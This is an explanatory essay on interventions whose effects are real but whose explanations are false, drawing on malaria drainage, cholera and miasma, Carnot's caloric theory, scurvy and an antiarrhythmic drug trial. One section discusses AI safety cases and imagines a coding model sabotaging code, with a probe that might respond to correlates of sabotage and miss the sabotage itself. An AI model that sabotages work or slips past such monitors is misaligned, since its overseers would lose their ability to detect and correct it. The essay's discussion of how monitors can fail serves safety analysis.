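# When interventions work but the explanation of why they work is false

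## What does it mean for an intervention to work for the wrong reason?

An intervention is a deliberate change to a system, intended to produce a particular effect, such as giving a patient a drug, heat-treating an alloy, or editing the numbers inside a language model. It works for the wrong reason when it produces that effect through a different mechanism from the one its users believe in. This has happened in medicine, engineering and machine learning, and in at least one case the mistaken explanation lasted for centuries.

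Someone who recommends an intervention usually makes three claims at once. The *effect claim* is that the intervention produces the effect under the conditions in which people tested it. The *mechanism claim* is that it does so through particular causes in a particular order. The *extrapolation* is that it will also work under other conditions, such as with new patients, another supplier, a larger model or a longer span of time. Good evidence for the effect tends to make the explanation sound right too, so it is easy to confuse these claims. But the effect claim can be true while the mechanism claim is false. The extrapolation is then doubtful, because people usually rely on the mechanism to decide where else the intervention will work.

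### Draining the marshes

Malaria is a disease of recurring fevers caused by *Plasmodium* parasites, which female *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. For most of European history, doctors blamed the air. *Malaria in Europe* (Boualam, Pradines and colleagues, 2021) traces the disease's name to the Italian for "bad air". The French crown adopted a policy of draining marshes in 1599. Alphonse Laveran did not establish that a parasite causes malaria until 1880, and Ronald Ross in India and Giovanni Battista Grassi's group in Italy worked out the mosquito's role only between 1897 and 1899.

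The British physician John MacCulloch set out a detailed version of the bad-air theory in *Malaria; an Essay on the Production and Propagation of This Poison*, which an anonymous American reviewer discussed in 1830. According to the theory, an invisible poison that chemists could not detect formed where plant matter lay in ground that was wet in some places and dry in others, and the wind could carry it for miles. Believers could point to real patterns. In Mauritius, according to a speaker in *Preventive Medicine at Panama*, 95 per cent of children living a few yards from a marsh had enlarged spleens, a mark of repeated malaria, compared with 30 per cent or less of those further away. Either a poison that thins out in the wind or an insect that breeds in the marsh and flies only a limited distance would produce that gradient.

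The claim about the effect is that draining a marsh reduces malaria among people nearby. Gachelin, Garner and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Evidence and strategies for malaria prevention and control* that water management almost certainly contributed to the decline of malaria in Europe, though perhaps less than people often claim. In *Malaria in Britain*, Kuhn, Campbell-Lendrum and colleagues (2003) attribute at least 20 per cent of the drop in Britain between 1840 and 1910 to the combined effect of shrinking marshland and growing herds of cattle, which mosquitoes can bite instead of people. Better living conditions and cheaper quinine also helped, according to *Assessing the future threat from vivax malaria in the United Kingdom*.

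Italian officials claimed much more for their own land reclamation. They reported that malaria deaths in the reclaimed districts fell from 500 to 63 per million a year between 1900 and 1923, while the rate elsewhere stayed near 400. The Dutch zoologist Nicolaas Swellengrebel, who sat on the League of Nations' malaria commission, was not convinced. Gachelin and colleagues point out that malaria in Italy had been declining for fifty years for many reasons, and that nobody had run a controlled comparison. Drainage could also do harm. The 1830 reviewer conceded that lands drained expressly to destroy malaria had "frequently become much more unhealthy than before". The effect claim therefore holds only in a modest form, which is that drainage helped in many places, though nobody can now say with much precision by how much.

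The mechanism claim was false. Believers in bad air thought that drainage left less vegetation to rot, so less poison rose into the air for people to breathe in. Drainage in fact removes the still water in which *Anopheles* mosquitoes lay their eggs, so fewer larvae grow into adults and fewer bites carry the parasite from the sick to the healthy. Either mechanism would reduce fevers, so counting fevers around drained marshes could not show which one was real.

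### Where the two explanations part

The difference between a true explanation and a false one appears when someone extrapolates from it. Someone who blames bad air has good reason to get rid of the smell and leave the water. MacCulloch favoured fires, which he thought would dry and stir the air. He reported that a man in charge of woodcutters in Africa lit thirty earthen furnaces every day and saw his sick list shrink from forty or more to one. (If the story is true, smoke may have driven off the mosquitoes.) Some doctors even wanted more water, because they believed the poison needed half-dry mud and that a marsh wholly under water ought to be safe. *Dr. Ferguson on the Nature and History of Marsh Poison*, a review of one doctor's work in the West Indies, gives the town of Castries in St Lucia as an example.

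Flooding may sometimes have worked. *Sanitation in Panama*, William Crawford Gorgas's account of running American health work in Havana and on the Panama Canal, describes the larvae of malaria mosquitoes hiding from small fish in the grass and algae at the edges of ponds. A deep, steep-sided lake would offer them little shelter. But the result would then depend on the lake's edges, plants and fish, which nobody who believed in bad air had a reason to inspect.

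The theory's harshest test came in Havana, with another disease, yellow fever. A different mosquito carries it, but doctors in 1898 explained it in much the same way, as a product of filth. When the United States army occupied the city that December, its officers tried to get rid of the disease by cleaning the city. Gorgas believed that they made Havana cleaner than any city had ever been. Yellow fever deaths then rose from 103 in 1899 to 310 in 1900, and the cleanest districts suffered most. The mosquito that carries yellow fever breeds in clean rainwater, in cisterns, barrels and blocked roof gutters. In February 1901 the health department began covering cisterns and pouring oil on puddles. Eighteen people died of yellow fever that year, and the disease almost disappeared from the city after September.

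By Gorgas's figures, deaths from malaria in Havana fell from 1,907 in 1898 to 325 in 1900, before the mosquito work began, while the army was still cleaning the city on the theory that filth caused disease. The fall is more likely due to the end of a war, since malaria deaths had risen about ninefold between 1895 and 1898. But anyone who looked only at malaria might have credited the cleaning.

A false mechanism also leads people to permit things that they ought to forbid. The French company that first tried to dig the Panama Canal built a good hospital at Ancon, on a hill above Panama City. Linda Hall Library's *Fighting the Fever* recounts that the staff stood the bedposts in trays of water to keep ants off the patients, and put water-filled clay rings around the plants in the grounds. At Colón the French built over the sea to catch the breeze and fitted no screens. According to the theory,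 fresh air and clean water were exactly what was needed. Gorgas reported that 1,200 patients died of yellow fever at Ancon in nine years, including some who had come in with nothing worse than a broken leg. He added that Americans would probably have done no better in 1884. The trays, where mosquitoes could breed, are an example of a *hidden failure*, one that the tests did not show and that the false mechanism claim gave no reason to look for.

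Even repeating the same intervention successfully can depend on knowing the mechanism. An ordinary engineer drains a hollow between two hills with one ditch down the middle, which is enough for farming. But water still seeps from the slopes, and mosquitoes breed in the wet patches on either side of the ditch. Joseph Le Prince, who ran the malaria work under Gorgas, cut ditches along the hillsides to catch the seepage. Someone who thought drainage prevented malaria by drying out vegetation would probably have considered both jobs finished.

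### False, incomplete, unknown or simplified

Bad air was a false mechanism because the poison does not exist. An explanation can also be true but incomplete. In Malaya, a doctor named Watson found that the main local carrier of malaria, *Anopheles umbrosus*, bred only in the thick shade of trees. He reasoned that clearing the jungle would remove it, and hospital admissions for malaria did fall after the clearing. He was right about *umbrosus*, but Gachelin and colleagues explain that the clearing also made room for another carrier, *Anopheles maculatus*, which breeds in sunlit ground. An incomplete mechanism can mislead people as badly as a false one, but it is easier to correct because most of it can be kept.

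People sometimes use a treatment without knowing how it works. Europeans were taking cinchona bark, the source of quinine, for fevers in the seventeenth century, some two hundred years before anyone saw the parasite that quinine kills. A doctor who says only that the bark stops fevers makes no claim about the mechanism, so cannot be wrong about it. But without knowing the active ingredient, buyers could hardly check what they were getting. Boualam and colleagues write that traders confused the real bark with that of related trees containing little or no quinine, and that use of cinchona declined for a time because people thought it useless or dangerous.

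Another kind of explanation is a useful simplification, which is wrong in detail but accurate enough to guide a decision. Gorgas describes a gang of railway labourers who slept in screened box cars beside a Panama swamp. Le Prince sent a man through the cars every day to kill whatever mosquitoes he could find. A mosquito that bites a malaria patient needs about ten days before it can pass the disease on, so it would have to escape ten searches in a row. If the catcher found only half of them each day, a given mosquito's chance of lasting that long would be (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. The real delay varies with temperature, and some mosquitoes hide better than others, but the estimate was good enough for deciding to hire a mosquito-catcher. The men stayed for months with little malaria, but they also had screens and daily quinine, so we can't credit the catching alone.

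### Why a trial can do without a mechanism

Nobody needs to know how an intervention works in order to establish that it does. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives it. A coin toss takes no account of age, wealth, diet or anything else, so the two groups are alike on average in every respect, including those that nobody has thought of. Write *Y*(1) for the outcome that a person would have with the intervention and *Y*(0) for the outcome without it. No one can observe both for the same person. But if the coin toss *T* is independent of both, then

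$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

The left side of the equation is the difference between the two groups' averages, which a researcher can measure, and the right side is the average effect of the intervention. Neither side specifies how the intervention produced that effect.

In 1903 Ernest Edwin Waters described an experiment in the prison colony on the Andaman Islands. Thirty-seven women slept under mosquito nets and were admitted to hospital at a rate of 1,007 per 1,000. Among prisoners who took quinine instead the rate was 2,421, and among those who had neither it was 4,177. This was not a randomised trial, because someone chose the thirty-seven women, but they could have been chosen at random. Someone who believed that bad air caused malaria could have run the same experiment, got the same numbers and concluded that the muslin nets worked by filtering the air.

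Such a trial supports the effect claim for those prisoners, in that jail, with those nets. A drainage trial would be harder to run because everyone around a marsh shares its mosquitoes. Researchers would have to choose at random which marshes to drain, and they would need many marshes.

### The same claims inside a language model

AI researchers now intervene on the inner workings of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A single layer of a large model may have several thousand of these numbers for each word or part of a word.

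A model's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* is a way of moving that point. In a toy model with two activations, if French text gives (3, 1) on average and English text gives (1, 1), the difference, (2, 0), is a direction associated with French. A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The activations *h* become *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α is the strength. Adding the French direction while a model answers an English question may make it answer in French.

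A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise a property from a model's activations without changing them. In the toy model, it could be the rule that the text is French if the first number is above 2. *Activation patching* replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with those from another run, to see what changes. A researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and paste in activations from a run on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the answer switches from Rome to Paris, the pasted activations caused the change.

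A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual recipe. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a list *z* that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds them as *b* + *Dz*, where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

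$$\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, Ω(*z*) is a penalty that favours using few features, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. Some features may respond mainly to text in one language. One system in their survey removes language features from the numerical summaries that a search engine compares, so that a query can find documents on the same subject in other languages.

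The search engine's results can support an effect claim. The claim that the original model uses those same features to keep track of language is a mechanism claim and needs other evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of claim and note that a feature can remain useful for control even when the mechanistic interpretation of it does not hold.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes the idea from a Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI. In AISI's scheme, tools that look inside a model can either detect misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or remove it. A developer might argue that a model is safe to use as a coding assistant because hired testers failed to make it sabotage any code, and because a probe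 would flag any attempt. The second reason depends on the mechanism claim that the probe responds to sabotage itself, and not to something that merely accompanied sabotage in the training examples. Whoever reviews the case has to decide how much less confident to be in it because this claim might be false.

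## How can a wrong theory lead to something that works?

People can end up with a working intervention and a false theory of why it works in at least four ways. They may find the intervention by trial and error and come up with the theory afterwards. They may blame something that usually accompanies the real cause, so that removing it also removes the cause. They may be right about how certain quantities depend on one another but wrong about what those quantities are. Or the intervention may do several things, and nobody has noticed the one that matters.

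### Trial and error first, theory afterwards

Archers made good bows long before anyone could calculate the forces in one. Perhaps they understood more than they could put into words, or perhaps each generation simply copied the best bows and kept any change that helped. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* that tested whether this kind of copying could improve a technology without people understanding how it works.

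In one experiment, students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. The wheel spins up more easily when its weights sit close to the axle, which gives it a lower moment of inertia, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is off the axle in the right direction. After the five attempts, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would roll down the track faster.

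Across fourteen chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Scores on the prediction test hardly changed, going from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47.

In another fourteen chains, students passed on a written theory as well, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and eighteen got an irrelevant one. The theories did affect what students tried. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels, and they did better on the test questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. Those who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. With only two factors, the gain and the loss cancelled out,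 but in a problem with twenty factors, a theory about one of them could keep people from trying the rest.

A group in Lyon led by François Osiurak doubted how understanding had been measured. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, points out that every question in the Lille test offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost a third of their marks. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

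*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with eighteen chains and also without the "no difference" option. Speed again rose, but it was unrelated to scores on the prediction test. It did correlate with the quality of the theories that participants wrote down, which improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare them. However, theories and wheels both improved along the chain, so the correlation can't show that better theories produced faster wheels.

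The builders probably understood something. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, an outside researcher, who observed that learners "do not tinker at random". But across the experiments, wheels improved when people could see and copy earlier results, and in the Lille chains they improved even though most of the theories participants passed on were partial or irrelevant. A good wheel is therefore weak evidence that its builder's explanation is correct.

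### The supposed cause travels with the real one

Many Victorian doctors and reformers blamed cholera, like malaria, on bad air, which they called miasma. Cholera is a bacterial infection that spreads mainly through water contaminated with human excrement. Because excrement also stinks, the smell and the bacteria were often present in the same streets.

The link between foul air and disease was close enough to show up in measurements. Philosopher Dana Tulodziecki's *Against Selective Realism(s)* (2016) describes how the chemist Robert Angus Smith shook distilled water in a bottle with as many as 200 changes of air and then measured the organic matter in the water. The amount varied about 22-fold between parts of Manchester, and this range matched the range in death rates. William Farr, the government's chief medical statistician, worked out a law relating mortality to population density that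 agreed closely with the figures for London's thirty statistical districts. Believers in miasma had predicted both patterns.

What they recommended was to get rid of the filth. Whether that prevented cholera depended on where the filth went, as this comparison shows:

| Intervention | Smell near houses | Sewage in drinking water | Cholera, if air carries it | Cholera, if water carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
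| Deodorise the waste | Less | Same | Falls | Unchanged |
| Flush it into the river people drink from | Less | More | Falls | Rises |
| Carry it away below the city | Less | Less | Falls | Falls |

According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, British towns at first banned cesspits for a time, in the 1840s and 1850s, and sent household and street refuse straight into rivers. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* reports that Edwin Chadwick, the most influential health reformer of the day, considered the pollution this would cause but judged it "almost inappreciable" compared with the harm of keeping filth in crowded districts. Towns that adopted the new methods quickly may have fouled their own drinking water.

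The physician John Snow pointed out in 1849 that people who caught cholera shared a water supply rather than the same air. Official statistics were little help in checking this, because they recorded what believers in miasma thought important, such as the height of the ground. They expected heavy, bad air to collect in low places. Until the statistician William Farr began recording where victims got their water in 1853, the statistics could not show the effect of contaminated water.

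In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames stank so badly that Parliament's committee rooms were usable only with deodorisers. People of all classes predicted pestilence, according to *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*, an early account. No epidemic followed, which should have counted against the belief that the smell itself was deadly. But the stink led Parliament to pay for the engineer Joseph Bazalgette's new sewers, which carried the waste to outfalls east of the city. *Causal narratives in public health* notes that when Bazalgette died in 1891, the press credited him with saving many lives.

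The sewers did protect London's drinking water, but miasma theory was not the only reason people wanted them. In 1857, Thomas Hawksley was already arguing in *Proposal for the Drainage of London* that sewage made rivers and springs carriers of "cholera poison", and he cited Snow and Farr. The success of the finished system could not settle the disagreement among its supporters, any more than the drained marshes could.

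### The right structure and the wrong contents

In the early nineteenth century, many physicists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used this theory to work out whether heat engines had a maximum possible efficiency. His *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* compared an engine to a waterfall. Falling water can do work, and all of it reaches the bottom. Carnot thought caloric likewise did work as it passed from the hot furnace to the cold condenser, without any being used up.

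Carnot's argument uses a reversible engine, which can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose that such an engine takes 1,000 joules of heat from the hot body and produces 200 joules of work, and that an inventor claims to get 250 joules of work from the same heat. If 200 of the inventor's joules drive the reversible engine backwards, then on the caloric theory all the heat returns to the hot body and 50 joules of work have come from nothing. The two engines could repeat this forever. Carnot called this "inadmissible" and concluded that no engine can do better than a reversible one. The limit depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, so replacing steam with air or alcohol vapour cannot raise it.

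Carnot did not know how the limit varied with temperature. The modern formula came after Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had rebuilt his theory without caloric around 1850. Write *Q*<sub>h</sub> for the heat that an engine takes in, *Q*<sub>c</sub> for the heat that it discharges and *W* for the work that it does. Energy is conserved, so *W* = *Q*<sub>h</sub> − *Q*<sub>c</sub>. Thomson's absolute temperature scale, measured in kelvins (K), makes *Q*<sub>c</sub>/*Q*<sub>h</sub> equal to *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub> for a reversible engine. The greatest possible efficiency is therefore

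$$\frac{W}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

A perfect engine with a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 293 K (20 °C) has an efficiency of 1 − 293/373, or about 0.214. Out of every 1,000 joules of heat, it would turn about 214 into work and discharge the other 786.

Carnot wrongly assumed that the condenser receives all 1,000 joules. Steam engines of his time were less than 5 per cent efficient, according to *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'* (2025), so at least 950 joules did reach the condenser. Nobody noticed the error because instruments of the day could not reliably detect so small a shortfall. The article suggests that the mistake may have been fortunate, since it led Carnot to the comparison with falling water.

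Carnot's result depended on the premise that nobody can get unlimited work for free, which needed some repair. With the heat counted correctly, the inventor's engine takes in 1,000 joules and discharges 750. The reversed engine uses 200 joules of work to move 800 joules of heat out of the cold body. The furnace ends up unchanged, the cold body has lost 50 joules of heat, and 50 joules of work have appeared. This conserves energy but violates the second law of thermodynamics. In Thomson's version of that law, no engine can run in a cycle just by cooling a single body and turning all the heat into work. Carnot's conclusion still follows if this law replaces his premise.

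*Democritus and the motive power of fire* (2011) reads Carnot more flatteringly, taking "caloric" to mean entropy, which for a reversible transfer equals the heat divided by the absolute temperature. Entropy does pass through a reversible engine undiminished. In the example above, the entropy taken in (1,000/373) and the entropy given out (786/293) are both about 2.68 joules per kelvin. This helps explain why a theory with a conserved fluid in it worked so well. But Carnot writes in a footnote that he uses "quantity of caloric" and "quantity of heat" interchangeably, which counts against this reading.

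### One intervention with several effects

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that can release poisonous amounts of cyanide. People who depend on the bitter varieties prepare them in a long series of steps, which may include grating, soaking, draining and cooking. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* reports that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes communities that pass these steps on without understanding the reasons for some of them.

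Suppose a cook believes that the purpose of soaking manioc is to soften it. Soaking does soften the root, but it also helps to remove cyanide, and softening alone does not make the food safe. The method works as long as she keeps soaking the manioc, but if she gets a machine that softens it in minutes, she has every reason to stop. The meal may taste much the same, and the harm from small doses of cyanide can take a long time to appear.

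Drugs that act on targets their designers did not intend can also work this way. So can batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a neural network during training. The wheel in Lille is a simple physical example, because moving one weight changes both the wheel's moment of inertia and its centre of mass. A student with a theory about only one of these could make the wheel faster and credit the wrong change.

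### Does success show that a theory is true?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a theory's success is evidence that it is true. Scientific realists hold that we have good reason to believe our best theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in 1975, when he wrote that any other philosophy makes the success of science "a miracle". People reason in much the same way when they take a cure as proof of the doctor's explanation. Bas van Fraassen's alternative, as *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* summarises it, is that science need only get the observable facts right, which a false theory can do.

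Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered Putnam with a list of a dozen theories that had once been successful although their central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing. The list includes caloric, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off), the four humours of ancient medicine and the ether that light waves supposedly travelled through. He guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms we think refer to something real, one could find "half a dozen" successful theories whose terms do not. He also gave examples of the reverse, such as Alfred Wegener's theory, which was right that continents move but was unsuccessful for some thirty years.

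Laudan's standard of success was generous, and he offered no count to support the six-to-one ratio. Even if the ratio were right, success could still be good evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* illustrates this point, which Peter Lewis made in 2001. Suppose that one theory in fifty is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones then succeed. Most successful theories are false, yet learning that a theory succeeds raises the probability that it is true from 2 to 29 per cent. How strongly success supports a theory depends on how common true theories are and how easily false ones succeed. The cases above suggest that false theories succeed quite easily when the only test is whether the intervention works.

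Moti Mizrahi instead picked 40 theories at random from 124 he had collected, and found that scientists still accepted 72 per cent of those 40. But Laudan's examples call into question whether the theories scientists now accept are true, so the sample does not settle much.

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos defended realism more selectively, arguing that a successful theory can be partly false as long as the parts responsible for its success are true, or nearly so. Peter Vickers later refined the idea, arguing that if a false claim contributes to a prediction only because it implies a weaker claim that would have been enough, realists need to believe only the weaker one. For example, someone who says that the passengers are 50 kilograms too heavy for the boat may have the figure wrong, but "too heavy" is enough to predict that the boat will sink.

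This works fairly well for caloric. Psillos argued that the theory's successes never required heat to be a material substance. It is harder to apply to miasma. Tulodziecki argues that claims about rotting matter and the air helped produce the predictions about Manchester's air and London's death rates, and that scientists later rejected those claims. A realist might reply that the predictions needed only the claim that disease is most common where there is most filth. That is probably true of Farr's law, since crowded districts were dirty in every way. It is less clearly true of Smith's measurements, because he looked for organic matter in the air only on the theory that the danger was there.

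Even where the selective defence succeeds, it may come too late to be useful. Psillos holds that the physical make-up of the ether was never essential to the theory of light. But as Kyle Stanford points out in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), nineteenth-century physicists considered whether anything other than a mechanical medium could carry light waves, and decided that it could not. They were confident about the part that later physicists discarded. Stanford argues that if the leading experts on a theory could not identify which parts were responsible for its success, we have little reason to trust our own judgement about which parts of today's theories are responsible for theirs.

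Psillos replied that scientists can sometimes do it without hindsight. Albert Einstein accepted that Newton's law of gravity correctly explained most of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, and he could credit Newton with that success without relying on his own new theory. Carnot only partly managed it. In a footnote he admitted that his theory assumed a body always contains the same quantity of heat when it returns to the same state, and he added that the principles behind the theory of heat needed careful examination. He had found the weak premise, but he wrote that to deny it "would be to overthrow the whole theory of heat", and he did not see that his own limit would survive. He later gave up caloric in private notes, but *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* points out that these appeared only in 1878, too late to influence anyone.

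Vickers argues in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the pmi* (the "pessimistic meta-induction", or argument from past failures) that to answer Laudan, a realist need only show that the particular false assumption in each historical example was unnecessary. The realist does not also have to say which parts of a current theory deserve belief. That may be enough to defend realism, but extrapolation depends on identifying those parts. An engineer deciding in 1850 where to send a town's sewage had to know beforehand whether the air or the water carried cholera, and he could not learn it from earlier clean-ups that had improved both.

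## What happened in medicine when the explanation was wrong?

Doctors constantly extrapolate from ideas about how treatments work. They swap one ingredient for another, give a drug to a different kind of patient, or judge a drug by a heart trace because waiting for deaths would take too long. Medicine is a good field for studying what happens when these ideas are wrong, because navies, hospitals and drug companies count who falls ill and who dies.

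### Lemon juice and the acid theory

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The gums swell and turn purple, the teeth loosen, dark patches spread over the legs, and without treatment the patient dies. Most animals make the vitamin, but humans have to eat it, and sailors living on salt meat and biscuit got almost none. Lloyd, in *The Conquest of Scurvy*, reports that the Channel Fleet landed 2,400 cases of scurvy after a six-week cruise in 1780.

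In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sick sailors, two men to each, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons did best. The Admiralty did not order a general issue of lemon juice until 1795. Ulrich Tröhler, writing for the James Lind Library, thinks the delay was more reasonable than it looks. Lind's cure was one of many proposed, and he recommended preserving the juice by heating it for hours, which destroys much of the vitamin C. Surgeons who tested the preserved juice saw little benefit.

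Once ships carried properly preserved juice, scurvy almost vanished from the Navy. Scurvy admissions to the naval hospital at Haslar fell from 1,457 in 1780 to two in the whole period from 1806 to 1810, according to an essay on the website Idle Words. Nobody ran a controlled comparison across the fleet, and other conditions at sea were improving too. But ships blockading French ports could now stay out for two years, which would earlier have crippled their crews.

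Many people thought the juice worked because it was acid. In July 1800 Thomas Trotter, a naval physician who had helped persuade the Admiralty, believed he had shown that the acid alone was enough. *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* describes how a manufacturer named Coxwell turned lemon juice into crystals by boiling it, binding the acid to a chalky base and then freeing it with a stronger acid. One patient's gums stopped bleeding after his first dose of the crystals, and his blotches were changing colour by the third day, although he was still eating salt meat. A surgeon on HMS *Superb* told Trotter that men taking the crystals had returned to duty while men with milder scurvy who took ordinary lemon juice were still on the sick list.

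Pure citric acid does not cure scurvy, so these reports need another explanation. The crystals may have contained some vitamin C as an impurity, although Coxwell's process ought to have removed most of it. The ordinary juice may have been old and weak, which would have made the crystals look good by comparison. Or the men may have eaten fresh food that their surgeons did not record. Trotter was puzzled that the acid could keep its powers after so much chemical processing, and wrote that "here all conjecture must stop". He also advised captains to keep giving their crews fresh meat and vegetables as often as they could.

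Lind's trial had already produced evidence against the acid theory. Two of the men drank vinegar and another two took elixir of vitriol, which was mostly dilute sulphuric acid, and neither pair recovered as the fruit-eaters did. These results didn't rule out that the particular acid in lemons was the cure, but limes are full of the same acid.

Around 1860 the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. Lloyd finds it hard to establish exactly why. Limes were cheaper, they grew on British plantations, and their botanical name made them sound like a variety of lemon. The acid theory was only one reason for the change, but it removed an obvious objection. Anyone who tasted lime juice could tell that it was at least as sour as lemon juice.

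The Navy's ration was one ounce of juice a day. By Lloyd's rough figures, that would supply about 13 milligrams of vitamin C from fresh lemons or 7 from fresh limes. A person needs about 10 milligrams a day to prevent scurvy, so even the lemon ration was only slightly more than enough. The lime juice was also not fresh. According to *Idle Words*, it stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper help to destroy the vitamin. When researchers tested samples of the juice on animals in 1918, many of the samples did not prevent scurvy at all.

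For years nobody noticed, because steamships had made voyages shorter and a healthy person can go for months without vitamin C before falling ill. In 1875 George Nares took two ships, *Alert* and *Discovery*, to the Arctic. Two men in a sledging party developed scurvy within days of leaving the ship, and half the party were sick within five weeks. Some men who had stayed on board and drunk lime juice every day also fell ill.

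An official committee blamed the outbreak on Nares for leaving lime juice out of the sledging rations. That may have made things worse, but men who fell ill within days of setting out must already have been short of the vitamin on board. Other doctors blamed shipboard conditions. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes an influential naval manual of 1858 that recommended lime juice but held that damp and impure air made scurvy worse. Weak juice is now the most likely explanation, although we cannot tell from the 1918 samples how weak Nares's own supply was.

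By 1900 some experts had stopped believing in lime juice. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an editorial in a medical journal, describes the work of Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley, who thought that scurvy was slow poisoning by tainted meat. They fed one group of monkeys meat from freshly opened tins, a second group sour meat from tins opened days before, and a third group the sour meat plus an apple or a banana every day. The first group stayed well and the other two fell ill, though the monkeys given fruit were less sick. The editorial notes that two or three dozen experiments were too few to settle the question. The fruit's partial benefit is easier to explain if scurvy comes from a missing nutrient than if it comes from a poison.

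Almroth Wright, a professor at the army's medical school, concluded almost the opposite of what Trotter had. *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900) summarises his view that scurvy came from too much acid in the diet and that doctors should treat it with salts to make the blood more alkaline.

The theory that tainted meat caused scurvy led to some good advice, because fresh meat contains vitamin C. On Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which left in 1901, the doctors inspected every tin for signs of decay, but men still got scurvy. Scott then switched the crew to fresh seal, the doctor grew some watercress, and the disease disappeared. Scott wanted to take seal meat on the long sledge journey south, but it was too heavy, so he had it boiled repeatedly to remove the water. As far as he knew, the meat would work as long as it was untainted, and it still was. But the boiling had destroyed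 the vitamin C, and all three men on the journey developed scurvy.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. People who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would also prevent some of the deaths. The extra beats served as a *surrogate outcome*, something researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters, assuming that the two change together.

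The drugs suppressed the extra beats well, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also saved lives. It studied encainide and flecainide, which American regulators had already approved, and a third drug, moricizine. Every patient first tried the drugs while a portable recorder counted their heartbeats. By March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase, and one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 entered the main trial, which randomly assigned each person either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. This design favored the theory because it excluded people whose extra beats the drugs had not suppressed.

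An independent board reviewed the figures in April 1989 and found that people on encainide or flecainide were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The organisers stopped that part of the trial within days. In the final count, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports, 63 of the 755 people taking either drug had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The encainide arm had 432 patients and its placebo arm 425, while flecainide had 323 and 318. The deaths divide by cause as follows:

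| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs at the time. Many of them had other heart conditions and had never had a heart attack, so dividing 200,000 by 21 would not give a national death toll.

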